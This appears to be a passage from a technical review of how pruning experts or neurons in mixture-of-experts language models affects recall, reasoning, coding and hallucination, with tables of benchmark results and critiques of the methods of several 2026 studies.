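| REAP, 50% | programming | 50.7 | 51.8 | 55.7 |
| | web pages | 49.5 | 59.6 | 0.3 |

Deleting a quarter of the experts, chosen by their activation norm on web pages, lowered the model's multiple-choice score by less than one point but reduced its coding score to zero. When the same method used programming exercises instead, it preserved the coding score but lowered the multiple-choice score by nearly 12 points. In each case, the deleted experts were unimportant only for the kind of text used to choose them.

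Lasby and colleagues report that most models pruned with web pages could no longer write coherently when given coding tasks. Such a model would fail any test that required a written answer, including one about simple facts, so a coding score of zero does not show that it lost its knowledge of programming in particular.

### Why multiple choice can hide a loss of recall

Most multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without having it write an answer, and mark the question correct if the right option is the most probable. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Canada is" and the intact model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 to Ottawa, Toronto, Vancouver and Montreal. After pruning, these are 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and the word "the" has a probability of 0.30. The question still counts as correct because Ottawa ranks first among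 the options, but if the pruned model completed the sentence freely, it would write "the" and might never reach the answer.

Errors can also build up when a model writes freely, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. Lasby and colleagues found that pruned models' predictions started close to the original model's and moved further away as the answer went on, so a multiple-choice test measures only the start of this divergence.

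Merging replaces several experts with an average of their weights instead of deleting some of them. It can severely damage creative writing even when multiple-choice scores stay close to those of a pruned model. When HC-SMoE, a merging method, halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model scored 54.2% on multiple choice, slightly above REAP's 51.8%, but only 0.8% on creative writing, compared with 71.8% for REAP.

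None of the benchmarks Lasby and colleagues used measures free recall of facts. A pruning study could add such a test with little extra work by asking MMLU questions without their options, as Bandarkar and colleagues did for prehistory. If the score without options fell after pruning while the score with them stayed about the same, the model could still recognise facts that it could no longer produce.

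### Mosaic Pruning and transfer to other domains

Hu and colleagues argue that pruning on general text keeps experts that are moderately useful everywhere and deletes those that matter greatly for a specialised subject. They try to keep one expert of each kind. Their method first reserves some places in each layer for the experts that best reproduce the layer's output. It then groups calibration tokens with similar vectors, forming one group for each remaining place.

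Next, the method runs each remaining expert alone and measures how badly it reproduces the layer's output on each group of tokens. Suppose expert P has errors of 1, 2 and 5 on three groups, Q has errors of 2, 4 and 9, and R has errors of 6, 3 and 1. P and Q both do best on the first group and worst on the third, so the method treats them as similar, while R has the opposite pattern. The method then clusters similar experts and keeps the one in each cluster whose activity is most concentrated on particular tokens.

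Hu and colleagues compared this with the exhaustive search of Lu, Liu and colleagues, which they calibrated on web pages. The table shows the results for Mixtral, which normally has eight experts per layer. The general average covers seven benchmarks, and HumanEval tests how well a model writes short programs.

| Experts kept per layer | Method | General average | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
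| 8 | none | 75.5 | 67.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 6 | exhaustive search | 72.7 | 61.1 | 28.7 | 82.3 |
| 6 | Mosaic Pruning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 | 83.5 |
| 4 | exhaustive search | 62.4 | 49.5 | 22.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Mosaic Pruning | 69.0 | 54.3 | 28.4 | 71.3 |

When the search kept four experts per layer, Mixtral lost almost all its ability to write programs, but its average on general benchmarks stayed respectable and barely reflected the loss. Mosaic Pruning kept the same number of experts and preserved most of the programming ability, so the loss depended on which experts the search removed, not just how many.

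The gains on specialised tasks may come more from Mosaic Pruning's calibration text, a mixture from several domains, than from its clustering. When Hu and colleagues ran the search on the same mixture, Mosaic Pruning still scored higher on the general benchmarks (74.0% against 72.8%), but they do not report this comparison for GSM8K or HumanEval. The mixture also makes the results a weak test of transfer to unfamiliar subjects, because it was meant to cover many subjects in advance.

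The HumanEval scores may be unreliable. Lasby and colleagues measured 52.4% for the same version of Mixtral with all its experts in place, so 83.5% after pruning is implausible unless the two groups used very different prompts or scoring. Hu and colleagues report an even stranger result for Qwen1.5-MoE, whose MMLU score rose from 37.4% to 55.6% when they deleted ten of the 60 experts in each layer.

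### Pruning for medicine

Benchmarks such as GSM8K measure whether a pruned model gets the right answer, but a model can start making unsupported claims while still completing its tasks. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues measured both task performance and unsupported claims for biomedical text in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). They pruned four models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, with 32 experts per layer; Qwen3-30B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with 128 each; and Qwen3.6-35B, with 256. They deleted between 12.5% and 87.5% of the experts in steps of 12.5 percentage points, without retraining.

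They compared six ways of choosing the experts: at random, by frequency, by total router weight, by activation norm, by REAP, and by EASY-EP. EASY-EP multiplies an expert's weighted output by how much the whole layer changes the direction of the token's vector. They calibrated on 128 biomedical instructions and repeated each run with three different samples.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the models' usefulness on tasks such as answering biomedical questions and finding disease names in text, and on multiple-choice medical exams. Qwen3.6 kept 96.7% of its original performance on the written tasks after REAP deleted three quarters of its experts. Deleting half the experts at random reduced performance by 18.8% for Qwen3.6 and 75.1% for GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also lost the most performance under the better methods, perhaps because each of its 32 experts does a larger share of the work.

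To measure reliability, they asked the models to summarise clinical trial reports and to write a related-work section from the abstracts of scientific papers. Three language models judged whether each text contained claims that the source did not support. The table gives the share of texts with such hallucinations in some of the clearest cases. The scientific-paper results are for EASY-EP. The news summaries test the same models outside medicine.

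| Model | Source text | Fewer experts deleted | More experts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | scientific papers | 10.5% (37.5% deleted) | 17.3% (50% deleted) |
| Nemotron 3 | scientific papers | 20.1% (intact) | 44.7% (50% deleted) |
| Qwen3.6 | scientific papers | 11.9% (50% deleted) | 17.9% (75% deleted) |
| GPT-OSS | news | 1.3% (intact) | 11.1% (37.5% deleted) |
| Qwen3.6 | news | 2.7% (intact) | 12.2% (62.5% deleted) |

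Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that moderate pruning, up to about 50%, preserves usefulness in medicine without an immediate fall in reliability, while hallucinations become more likely at extreme ratios. The two Qwen models fit this conclusion well when the experts are chosen with REAP or EASY-EP. Nemotron 3 does not, since its hallucination rate more than doubled at 50%. GPT-OSS was also hallucinating more by 50%, although it kept 96.9% of its original performance on the written tasks.

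Outside medicine, usefulness and reliability began to fall when far fewer experts had been removed. GPT-OSS lost an average of 32.4% of its performance on general benchmarks after an eighth of its experts were removed.

### How pruned models can look reliable

Common automatic measures did not reflect much of the damage. ROUGE-L scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference. With 37.5% of its experts pruned at random, Qwen3.6 had a ROUGE-L of 0.135 on clinical trials, against 0.134 for the intact model. But when the judges compared the two models' summaries, they found that the pruned model's summary left out more crucial information 79% of the time.

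Counting errors can also mislead when texts differ in length. In direct comparisons with the intact Qwen3.6, the judges found more hallucinations in the pruned model's text in 51% of cases at 50% pruning, but in only 20% at 75%. At 75% pruning, the texts averaged 97 words, compared with 205 for the intact model, which left less room for mistakes. The share containing unsupported claims had risen, so the lower figure does not mean the model had become more accurate.

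The judges were least dependable where pruning was light. Yamaguchi and colleagues had three doctoral students mark 30 of the texts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether a text contained a hallucination, agreement between people and language models was 0.74 for moderate pruning but only 0.006 for pruning of 25% or less, though the lower figure is very uncertain because it is based on eight texts. Two of the three judges also missed a serious error at 25%, when a pruned Qwen3 changed a concentration from nanograms to milligrams per millilitre. So even if the hallucination rate appears flat under light pruning, it could hide small factual errors.

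The summaries test faithfulness to a source, not recall, because the facts they require are already in the prompt. A model could lose thousands of memorised facts and still summarise a trial correctly. The closest test of recall gave the model multiple-choice medical questions, each with a randomly chosen suggested answer to accept or reject. With half its experts deleted, Qwen3 scored 47.2% under EASY-EP and 20.7% under the activation norm. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that precise facts depend on specific experts, while simpler tasks draw on many. They did not test this by removing individual experts, and the questions may just have been harder.

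### Whether knowledge or reasoning falls first

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested their pruned models on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They used the same biomedical text to prune the models for every benchmark, unlike in the main REAP results. The table shows the results of deleting half the experts. It leaves out GPT-OSS, which scored only 5.6% on GSM8K before pruning.

| Model | Ranking used | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
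|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | intact | 80.1 | 83.5 | 93.9 |
| | frequency | 56.9 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| | activation norm | 55.9 | 83.6 | 88.2 |
| | REAP | 65.6 | 69.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6 | intact | 81.4 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| | frequency | 64.4 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| | activation norm | 68.0 | 86.2 | 78.0 |
| | REAP | 66.3 | 76.6 | 3.9 |
| Nemotron 3 | intact | 72.3 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| | frequency | 54.5 | 14.8 | 0.6 |
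| | activation norm | 52.6 | 37.2 | 25.4 |
| | REAP | 56.5 | 44.1 | 0.6 |

Pruning does not degrade benchmarks in a consistent order. With experts selected by activation norm, Qwen3 lost 24 points on MMLU and nothing on GSM8K. With experts selected by frequency, Qwen3.6 lost 17 points on MMLU and 77 on GSM8K. Under REAP, coding performance collapsed in all three models, while Qwen3 lost about 14 points each on MMLU and GSM8K.

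Equal falls in points do not mean equal losses, because guessing scores 25% on MMLU and close to zero on GSM8K. A fairer measure is the share of the margin above guessing that the model loses:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{pruned}}}{s_{\text{intact}} - s_{\text{guess}}}$$

By this measure, Qwen3 lost 26% of its margin on MMLU and 17% on GSM8K when pruned with REAP. Nemotron 3 lost 33% and 50%, so the benchmark with the larger loss differed between the two models even with the same method. Several MMLU subjects are medical, which probably helped all three models keep their MMLU scores.

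It is surprising that coding survived pruning by activation norm, because Lasby and colleagues found that pruning by the same score left Qwen3-30B-A3B unable to code after half as many deletions. The two groups used different versions of the model, which may explain the difference. Choosing experts based on biomedical instructions may also have kept experts that are needed for responding to any instruction and that ordinary web pages would not activate.

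### Three experts that the whole model needs

Some models can lose thousands of carefully chosen experts, but a few particular experts can be indispensable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies three in Qwen3-30B-A3B, numbered 68, 92 and 82, which sit in layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Removing all three raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts left it at 8.71 on average over five draws, and removing random experts from the same early layers left it at 8.70.

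For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. Removing the three experts lowered that mean from 11.5% to 1.7%.

Other models have such experts too. The table shows the effect of removing them.

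| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 77.8 → 56.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 55.0 → 41.8 | 37.8 → 9.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.8 → 42.5 | 57.3 → 24.3 |

The paper emphasises the damage to mathematics, but some of the contrast with MMLU arises because models can score points on MMLU by guessing. Mixtral lost 58% of its GSM8K score and 59% of its margin above guessing on MMLU. The damage was much worse when models had to write long chains of reasoning. In that mode, Qwen3's score on MATH-500 fell from 88.0% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The score of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, fell from 97.6% to 4.0% after it lost ten experts, although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18.

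### Extreme outputs and attention

The three experts in Qwen3 had maximum output values of 744, 540 and 430, far larger than those of any other expert in their layers. The router gives these experts very high weights on the first token of a text. Their outputs make a few entries in that token's vector very large, and those entries remain very large through nearly all later layers.

These extreme values affect attention. Each attention head spreads a total weight of one over the current token and those before it. Many heads put most of that weight on the first token, called an attention sink, even when its meaning is irrelevant. The sink plausibly gives a head somewhere harmless to put its weight when no other token matters. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, the extreme values make the first token a sink in these models. Removing the three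 experts eliminated those values and cut attention to the first token by roughly 90% in many layers. The weight then moved to other tokens, which disturbed how the model combined information throughout the text.

These few experts matter far more than the others, but nothing suggests that facts are concentrated in them. An expert that held particular facts should matter most for text about those facts, but the same experts stood out on web pages, Wikipedia, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, and also in the base model before its later training. Without its three important experts, Qwen3 still scored 76.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 79.5% when intact, so it could still use much of its knowledge.

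Another reason is that these models process tokens from left to right, so the first token's vector cannot depend on anything that comes after it. In "The capital of Canada is", an expert running on "The" receives no information about Canada and so cannot retrieve Ottawa. The experts may also do other work on later tokens. Removing them everywhere except at the first token would test this. If performance recovered fully, the experts would matter only because of the attention sink.

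Any removal experiment that happened to take out one of these experts would make the model fail to name Canada's capital, and fail on most other questions that need a written answer. Bandarkar and colleagues' filters excluded the first six layers of Qwen3, which contain all three experts.

### What it means when a score survives

A pruned model may keep its score on a test because the deleted experts did nothing useful for that test. REAP's mathematics results fit this explanation, since mathematics problems probably use a limited range of experts, which REAP identified from the calibration text. The deleted experts may still have been useful for other tasks.

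Another possibility is that several experts can do the same work. Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence of spare capacity when they added 128 general instructions to the biomedical calibration text for Qwen3.6. When EASY-EP deleted half the experts using the biomedical text alone, the model kept 69% of its original performance on general benchmarks. With the mixed text it kept 92%, and its score on medical exams only fell from 83.8% to 83.3%. Half the experts were therefore enough to keep most of the performance on both sets of tests, but a quarter were not. With 75% of experts deleted, the mixed text raised general performance from 39% to 60% of the original, but it lowered the medical score from 66.5% to 56.3% and doubled the hallucination rate on scientific papers to 35.8%.

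The benchmarks test only a tiny fraction of the facts a model stores, so they may miss the facts that pruning removed. Stable scores after pruning therefore do not show that experts hold duplicate copies of facts.

Random pruning probably can't show how many experts hold each fact, because it damages more than isolated facts. Deleting a random half of the experts would remove a fact about half the time if it depended on one expert, a quarter of the time if either of two experts could supply it, and three quarters of the time if it needed both. In Qwen3.6, such deletions lowered MMLU from 81.4% to 53.0%, a loss of almost exactly half the margin above guessing. This matches the prediction for one expert per fact, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the same deletions also cut GSM8K from 88.0% to 17.8%.

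A better test would split one model into two, each with half of the ordinary experts. Both would keep the experts that every task needs, including those behind the attention sink. Researchers would then ask both models the same questions without answer options. If both wrote "Ottawa", either each half could supply the fact or the shared parts could supply it alone. Removing all the ordinary experts would not show which explanation was right, because the model would probably stop working. Repeating the split many times would be more informative, because a fact that depended on one ordinary expert would always survive only in the model that contained that expert.

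## Whether knowledge follows the boundaries between experts

Most removal experiments switch off whole experts, because that is what routers select. But each expert in OLMoE contains 1,024 neurons, and each neuron can respond to different text. Suppose three neurons in expert A help link Canada to Ottawa, while most of the others help close brackets in mathematical notation. Removing A would disable both functions. If the link instead used a few neurons in each of four experts, removing any one expert might only weaken it, much as restoring one of Mixtral's two active experts recovered only part of what restoring both did. An experimenter might then conclude that the fact was spread widely, although it depended on only a dozen neurons.

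### Twelve neurons in Qwen1.5-MoE

He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, looked for the neurons that matter most for mathematics in Qwen1.5-MoE. Each neuron in this model has two rows of input weights, in matrices called gate and up, and one column of output weights, in a matrix called down. They scored neuron $j$ by

$$s_j = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{\text{gate}}_{jk}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{\text{up}}_{jk}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{\text{down}}_{kj}}\right)^2\right]$$

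where $L$ is the model's loss on a correct solution and $d$ is the length of a token's vector. Each derivative measures how fast the loss changes when one weight changes slightly. Because the formula squares the derivatives, a weight with a derivative of 0.1 counts 10,000 times as much as one with 0.001. He and colleagues averaged the score over 128 training problems from GSM8K and call it Fisher importance, after the Fisher information matrix, which describes how small changes in the weights alter a model's predictions. Removing a neuron is a large change, so the score may not predict its effect.

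They then set the output of the 12 highest-scoring neurons to zero. The routed experts have 1.35 million neurons in total according to the main text, but about 2.03 million according to an appendix. The appendix figure matches the model's 24 layers of 60 experts with 1,408 neurons each. The table shows scores in per cent. MBPP is another test of writing short programs, and C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese exams.

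| Test | Form of answer | Intact | 12 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | written solution | 35.9 | 0.8 |
| MATH | written solution | 13.0 | 1.1 |
| HumanEval | program | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| MBPP | program | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| MMLU | multiple choice | 59.3 | 53.4 |
| C-Eval | multiple choice | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| CMMLU | multiple choice | 60.7 | 59.3 |

He and colleagues conclude that removing these neurons destroys mathematical reasoning but largely preserves factual knowledge. However, all the tests of knowledge were multiple choice, which can hide a loss of recall, and even on one of these, MMLU, the model lost about 17% of its margin above guessing. The damaged model could also hardly write an answer to any of the maths problems in GSM8K. It repeated all or part of the question in 31% of its outputs, sometimes with the names changed, and wrote nothing in 7.5%. The share of outputs with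 complete step-by-step working fell from 60% to 4%.

The twelve neurons do not seem to be specific to mathematics either. He and colleagues also ranked neurons on seven other benchmarks, including MMLU, and these twelve were in the top half every time. Their average activations on GSM8K were between 7 and 450 times the median, and removing them cut attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers. They therefore resemble the three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that maintain the attention sink and that the whole model needs. He and colleagues suggest that long written answers depend on a stable sink, while choosing an option takes only one token. This explanation fits most of the results, but MBPP requires a written program, and the model still kept 69% of its score there.

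As a control, they removed the 4% of neurons that ranked in the bottom half on all eight benchmarks. This left attention to the first token almost unchanged, so the damage did not come simply from the number of neurons removed. But they did not remove twelve other neurons with similarly large activations, which they acknowledge might have disrupted attention in the same way. The score also favours neurons with large activations, because the derivative for an output weight is proportional to the neuron's activation.

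### Deleting experts or thinning them

He and colleagues compared two ways to remove the same number of parameters, which bears more directly on the choice of unit. They used Fisher scores to delete either half the experts in every layer or half the neurons across the whole model. Deleting neurons leaves every layer with its full number of experts but makes the experts narrower. The table shows average scores on nine general benchmarks for the two smaller models, and on six mostly mathematical ones for the other two.

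| Model | Intact | Half the experts deleted | Half the neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 43.3 | 26.4 | 43.4 |
| OLMoE | 35.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.3 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 70.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 |

In the smaller models, deleting neurons did far less harm than deleting whole experts. He and colleagues infer that important functions are spread across experts but concentrated in a few neurons within each, so deleting a whole expert removes necessary neurons along with useless ones. In the larger models, the difference almost disappears. One possible reason is that the formula they give for deleting experts rescales the remaining router weights, which would change how OLMoE normally weights its experts but not how Qwen3-30B-A3B does.

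The larger models also did better after pruning than before. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on GSM8K rose from 61.9% to 93.4% after it lost half its experts. He and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of behaviours, such as leaving reasoning unfinished, that stopped the model from using abilities it already had. The scores before pruning may therefore understate what the models could do, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

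Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, got a very different result for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model averaged 29% on eleven tasks after they pruned half its neurons by Fisher score, compared with 61% after they deleted half its experts by REAP and 78% when intact. They calculated the Fisher scores on GSM8K alone and removed neurons within each expert separately, while He and colleagues used a broader set of reasoning problems and ranked neurons across the whole model. Zhou and colleagues' own method of ranking neurons gave 53%, still below REAP. With only a quarter removed from GLM-4.7-Flash, their neuron pruning did slightly better than REAP, at 72% against 69%. Neither neurons nor experts are consistently the better unit to prune, and the ranking method and calibration text seem to matter at least as much as the choice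 of unit.

### Neurons that matter for one domain

Zhou and colleagues rank neurons by the size of what they add to the layer's output. For neuron $i$ in expert $e$, the score on a body of text $D$ is

$$I_i^e(D) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D}\left[g_e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2}\;\lVert w_i^e\rVert$$

where $g_e(t)$ is the expert's router weight on token $t$ (zero if it does not run), $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_i^e$ is its column of output weights. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active, the router often gives its expert a large weight, and its output vector is long.

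They calculated these scores in six models for nine kinds of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one set with written answers and one with multiple-choice questions, while code had only written answers. For each kind, they selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in every layer, once using 64 documents and again using 64 others. The two selections for the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Selections for different kinds shared only 15% to 24% on average, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

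These neurons partly follow expert boundaries. The tenth of experts with the most selected neurons held between 42% and 74% of them, compared with about 10% if the neurons were spread evenly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two samples of the same kind of text shared 66% of their selected neurons. Keeping the number selected in each expert but choosing the neurons at random would have given an overlap of 38%. Much of the consistency therefore comes from which neurons respond within an expert, which researchers cannot detect by removing the whole expert.

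Different kinds of text can also use different neurons in the same expert. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the selections of neurons for different kinds of text shared 16% of their neurons. They would have shared 29% if every expert had ranked its neurons in the same order for all text. Zhou and colleagues think this could reconcile two views in the research on routing. An expert can be used more for some domains, because it holds more of the neurons those domains use, and still be used for others.

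To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers removed the top 10% for one kind of text from every layer, then tested the models on the same subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this removes almost as many neurons from each layer as there are in 13 whole experts. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.6 | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
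|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | none | 87.2 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 43.9 | 37.2 |
| | code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | none | 76.4 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 19.9 | 68.2 |
| | mathematics, written | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C-Eval | none | 83.4 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 37.4 |
| | Chinese, written | 29.7 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 46.3 | 28.0 | 24.1 |
| | Chinese, multiple choice | 26.8 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 27.4 | 26.8 | 24.2 |

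Removing the code neurons also reduced every model's MBPP score to at most 0.40%. Zhou and colleagues compared these losses with two other removals of equal size. Removing the 10% of neurons with the lowest scores across many domains left coding and mathematics results within five points of the intact models. Removing a random 10% lowered results by at most 15.9 points, the drop for OLMoE on HumanEval (from 37.2% to about 21.3%). The number of neurons removed therefore cannot explain the collapse.

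These controls are less strict than they appear. Like random sets of experts, the random neurons are not matched for activity. A ranking by size of contribution would tend to include any neurons that maintain the attention sink, whatever text the researchers used. Zhou and colleagues also tested each removal only on the subject it targeted. They do not report whether a model without its code neurons could still do arithmetic or name Canada's capital, so the scores of zero could reflect general damage to the model.

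The Chinese exams show how much the format of the calibration text can matter. In Qwen3.5, removing the neurons selected using written Chinese lowered the C-Eval score by less than eight points, while removing those selected using Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered it by 47 points. The two sets of texts may cover different subjects, but the neurons selected using multiple-choice questions probably include many that help the model handle such questions in general.

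Answer format also distorted the results of a medical test. PubMedQA asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the intact Qwen1.5-MoE answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions, scoring 14.6%. After the neurons selected on medical multiple-choice questions were removed, it scored 46.4% because it mostly answered "yes" or "no". Zhou and colleagues exclude this result from their comparison because the higher score reflects a change in preferred answers, not better medical knowledge.

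None of these neuron removal experiments separates factual recall from skill or answer format, because the knowledge tests offer a fixed set of answers, while the tests that require the model to write its answer measure mathematics or programming.

### Experts with narrow tasks

Most of the evidence for treating whole experts as meaningful units comes from studies of what activates them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) began by testing whether neurons in MoE models have clearer roles than those in dense models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, from the activations of only a few neurons. A single neuron in an MoE model was often enough for near-perfect detection, and usually did better than the best single neuron in a dense model.

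The comparison gives MoE models some advantages. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best result from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to search, while a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. The models with the sparsest routing had the clearest neurons, but some of these also had the most experts.

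Next, they labelled whole experts. For each one, they gave a language model 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was especially large at some token and asked for a one-sentence description of the expert. A second model used the description to judge which of 20 other passages had activated the expert, as half of them had. Most descriptions led to an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and answering "yes" every time would give 0.67.

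Many of the labels are narrow. Expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer helps close brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Some labels come closer to factual knowledge. Expert 12 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to text about provinces, counties and districts in Iran and promotes place names. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE responds to role-playing games and helps expand "DR" to "Damage Reduction". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform specific tasks, often within a single domain, instead of covering broad subjects such as biology.

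To test whether the labels reflect an expert's effect on the output, they wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts, 20 for each. One prompt was "We need to address the elephant in the room". They expected the expert to run at the second "the" and to promote "room". They then measured the expert's direct contribution to the score of the target word:

$$A = \mathrm{LN}(g_e E_e(x)) \cdot u_{\text{room}}$$

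Here $u_{\text{room}}$ is the vector the model uses to score "room", and $\mathrm{LN}$ is a fixed linear approximation of the model's final rescaling step. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80% of the time.

Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but they did not switch off any experts. The calculation also omits any effect an expert has through later layers. Ranking among the top eight is a weak result in OLMoE, which runs only eight experts per token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any active expert that raises the target's score at all ranks in the top eight. The test shows that the labels help predict when an expert will run, but not that the model needs expert 12 to name a district in Iran or that the expert's other neurons do nothing else.

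Labels based on an expert's strongest responses may also miss what it does when it responds less strongly. Herbst and colleagues accept that a concept could be spread over several experts, and they do not claim that each expert has only one function. They recommend checking labels by removing the labelled experts.

### Training groups of experts to work alone

Knowledge might also be separable into groups of experts, even if single experts are too small a unit. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a model to make such groups usable on their own. In EMO, the router first chooses a pool of experts for the whole document, and each token can use only experts from that pool. If $p_t$ is the list of router probabilities for token $t$ in a document of $T$ tokens, the pool in each layer is

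$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

With $d = 32$, for example, the pool contains the 32 experts with the highest average probabilities. A physics article and a recipe can have different pools without anyone labelling them by subject. The pool size varies randomly between documents, so the model learns to work with different numbers of experts. The load-balancing loss covers many documents at once so that it does not conflict with the pools.

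Wang and colleagues compared EMO with an ordinary MoE model of the same design, trained on the same trillion tokens. Both have 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%), but lower on GSM8K (12.0% against 13.9%) and on average across five tests with written answers (57.9% against 59.7%).

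The researchers then kept only the experts that each model used most for a given subject, such as physics or history, and tested the model on that subject. EMO lost about one percentage point with a quarter of its experts and three points with an eighth. The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively in the same tests. With all its experts, the ordinary model scores only 17 points above guessing on MMLU, so a loss of 15 would leave it scoring little better than chance.

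This shows that training can produce groups of experts that work without most of the others, but not that ordinary training does. EMO's training rule forces the tokens in a document to share experts, so a small group has to learn everything needed to process that document. Wang and colleagues found that experts in their ordinary model specialised in surface features such as prepositions and punctuation, while EMO's experts formed groups that specialised in subjects. The ordinary model's collapse is direct evidence that its experts can't be separated in the same way, at least in a model of this size.

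The ordinary model might have collapsed because the deletion removed experts that it needs to read any sentence, even if all the experts that hold its physics facts were kept. The collapse therefore does not show that the model spreads each fact over most of its experts. EMO may have succeeded because its training included documents with very small pools, so that it learned to cope with missing experts, or because several groups hold copies of the same facts. Its success therefore does not prove that physics facts are found only in its physics group. Testing EMO on physics with the experts selected for history would help separate these explanations. The published losses come from tests of whole subjects, so they cannot show whether a single fact depends on one group.

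### Comparing units for a single fact

The best unit to remove depends on how the model stores the fact, which the experimenter does not know in advance. They could find out by removing the same number of neurons in different arrangements. In OLMoE, the first run could rank neurons on several prompts that ask for Canada's capital, then remove the top 1,024 wherever they are. A second run would remove 1,024 other neurons, taking the same number from each expert and matching the size of their contributions. A third would remove the one expert whose neurons rank highest overall, which also has 1,024 neurons. The table shows how each run would probably affect the answer if no backup could supply it.

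| What the link to Ottawa depends on | Top neurons removed | Matched neurons removed | Whole expert removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few neurons in one expert | lost | kept | lost |
| A few neurons in each of several experts | lost | kept | weakened |
| Most neurons in one expert | lost | weakened | lost |
| Many neurons in many experts | weakened | weakened | mostly kept |

The same approach could test groups by comparing 20 experts that usually run together with 20 equally active ones that do not.

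Neurons may not be the right unit either. A model can represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns, and removing them would then damage unrelated facts. OLMoE's 1,024 experts contain over a million neurons, so a search over neurons is also much more likely than a search over experts to find a set that happens to spoil one prompt. The experimenter should therefore choose the neurons using some wordings of the question and test the removal on others.
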